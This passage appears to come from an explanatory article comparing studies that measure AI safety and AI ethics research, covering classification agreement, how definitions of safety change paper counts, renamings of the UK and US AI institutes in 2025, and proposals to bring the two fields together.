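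The scores are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers, their agreement with the language model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

Silva and Oduro had language models classify papers by their titles and abstracts. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020. In 2025 they counted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. The growth in safety papers is far too large to be a classification error, but classifying a few dozen borderline papers differently could put ethics ahead in 2025.

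A study of 2,182 AI safety papers does not support the view that the field is preoccupied with extinction. Of these papers, 72% were mainly about interpretability, red-teaming or training models to follow human values. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling uncooperative systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Safety researchers often publish work on these last topics as preprints or company reports, which the study excludes, so the true share is probably higher.

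The safety papers also mentioned harm to people or social groups less often than the ethics papers did (about 11% compared with 78%). Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the instructions to the language models put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem, so they also checked the wording of the 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

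### How the definitions affect the counts

The studies differ mainly in how they define safety. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro reserve the word for highly capable systems and put robustness and explanations for narrower systems in a separate category. They matched 4,317 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's dataset with papers in their own and compared the labels.

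| Roytburg and Miller's label | Silva and Oduro: ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability (344 papers) | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree on which papers count as ethics, but only about a quarter of the papers classified as safety in one are classified that way in the other. Claims about the size or growth of safety research therefore mean little without a definition of safety.

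The choice matters especially for work that grew out of the three agendas. Roytburg and Miller list "explainability" and "distributional shift" as safety terms and "transparency" as an ethics term, so a paper on explaining loan refusals could be classed as either safety or ethics depending on its wording. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, new research on LIME or on altered photographs would usually count as neither.

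None of the studies covers the mid-2010s, so they cannot show whether the groups became more separate after 2016 or had hardly worked together before then.

### What governments did with the two labels

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept much of its safety agenda but dropped fairness. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias.

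The US government moved away from both labels. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the institute continued testing models for national security risks.

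The White House went further in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. An executive order against "woke AI" that month required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In these documents "bias" mostly means a political slant in a model's answers, whereas fairness researchers had used it for unequal treatment of groups. The Justice Department continued this shift in 2026 with an opinion against liability for disparate effects alone.

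In 2025, California and New York took up the safety agenda by passing laws that require the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro cite both laws as evidence that governments are turning away from harms to the public and towards catastrophes. The British decision supports their claim, but the US federal decision only partly supports it, because officials in Washington also objected to the word "safety".

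### Attempts to bring the fields together

Baum (2016) argued that some actions could address both near-term and long-term threats. He later suggested dividing AI researchers by whether they care about the effects of their work on society, which would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. He thought it would often be best in practice to emphasise near-term AI, because more researchers and politicians were interested in it.

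In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed basing AI policy work on incompletely theorised agreements, a legal idea in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, both camps could back a law requiring outside tests of AI models, one because the tests might reveal discrimination and the other because they might reveal dangerous abilities. The response to the 2023 letter shows the limits of this approach. The letter's critics also supported watermarking, but they did not want to support it in a document about the dangers of powerful AI.

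The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds an annual conference for safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller welcomed the conference but noted that its call for papers still tended to place the two fields in separate tracks. They recommended using reviewers from both fields and developing shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly.

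Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather connect problems than communities, partly because separate groups can pursue different ideas. Among other things, they suggest studying what happens when many AI systems interact, a subject that only six of the 163 papers addressed. Safety researchers worry that systems that are safe alone could be dangerous together. Ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components will share the same faults, so that, for example, employers using the same model all reject the same applicant.

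Differences in training could be harder to overcome than differences in priorities. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*, recruiting most of them through the association's conference. Participants generally agreed that studies of people provide useful evidence about AI's harms, but technical researchers tended to value such studies less and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Researchers who attend a joint conference are probably more open to the other field than most, so the gap between the two fields as a whole may well be wider.
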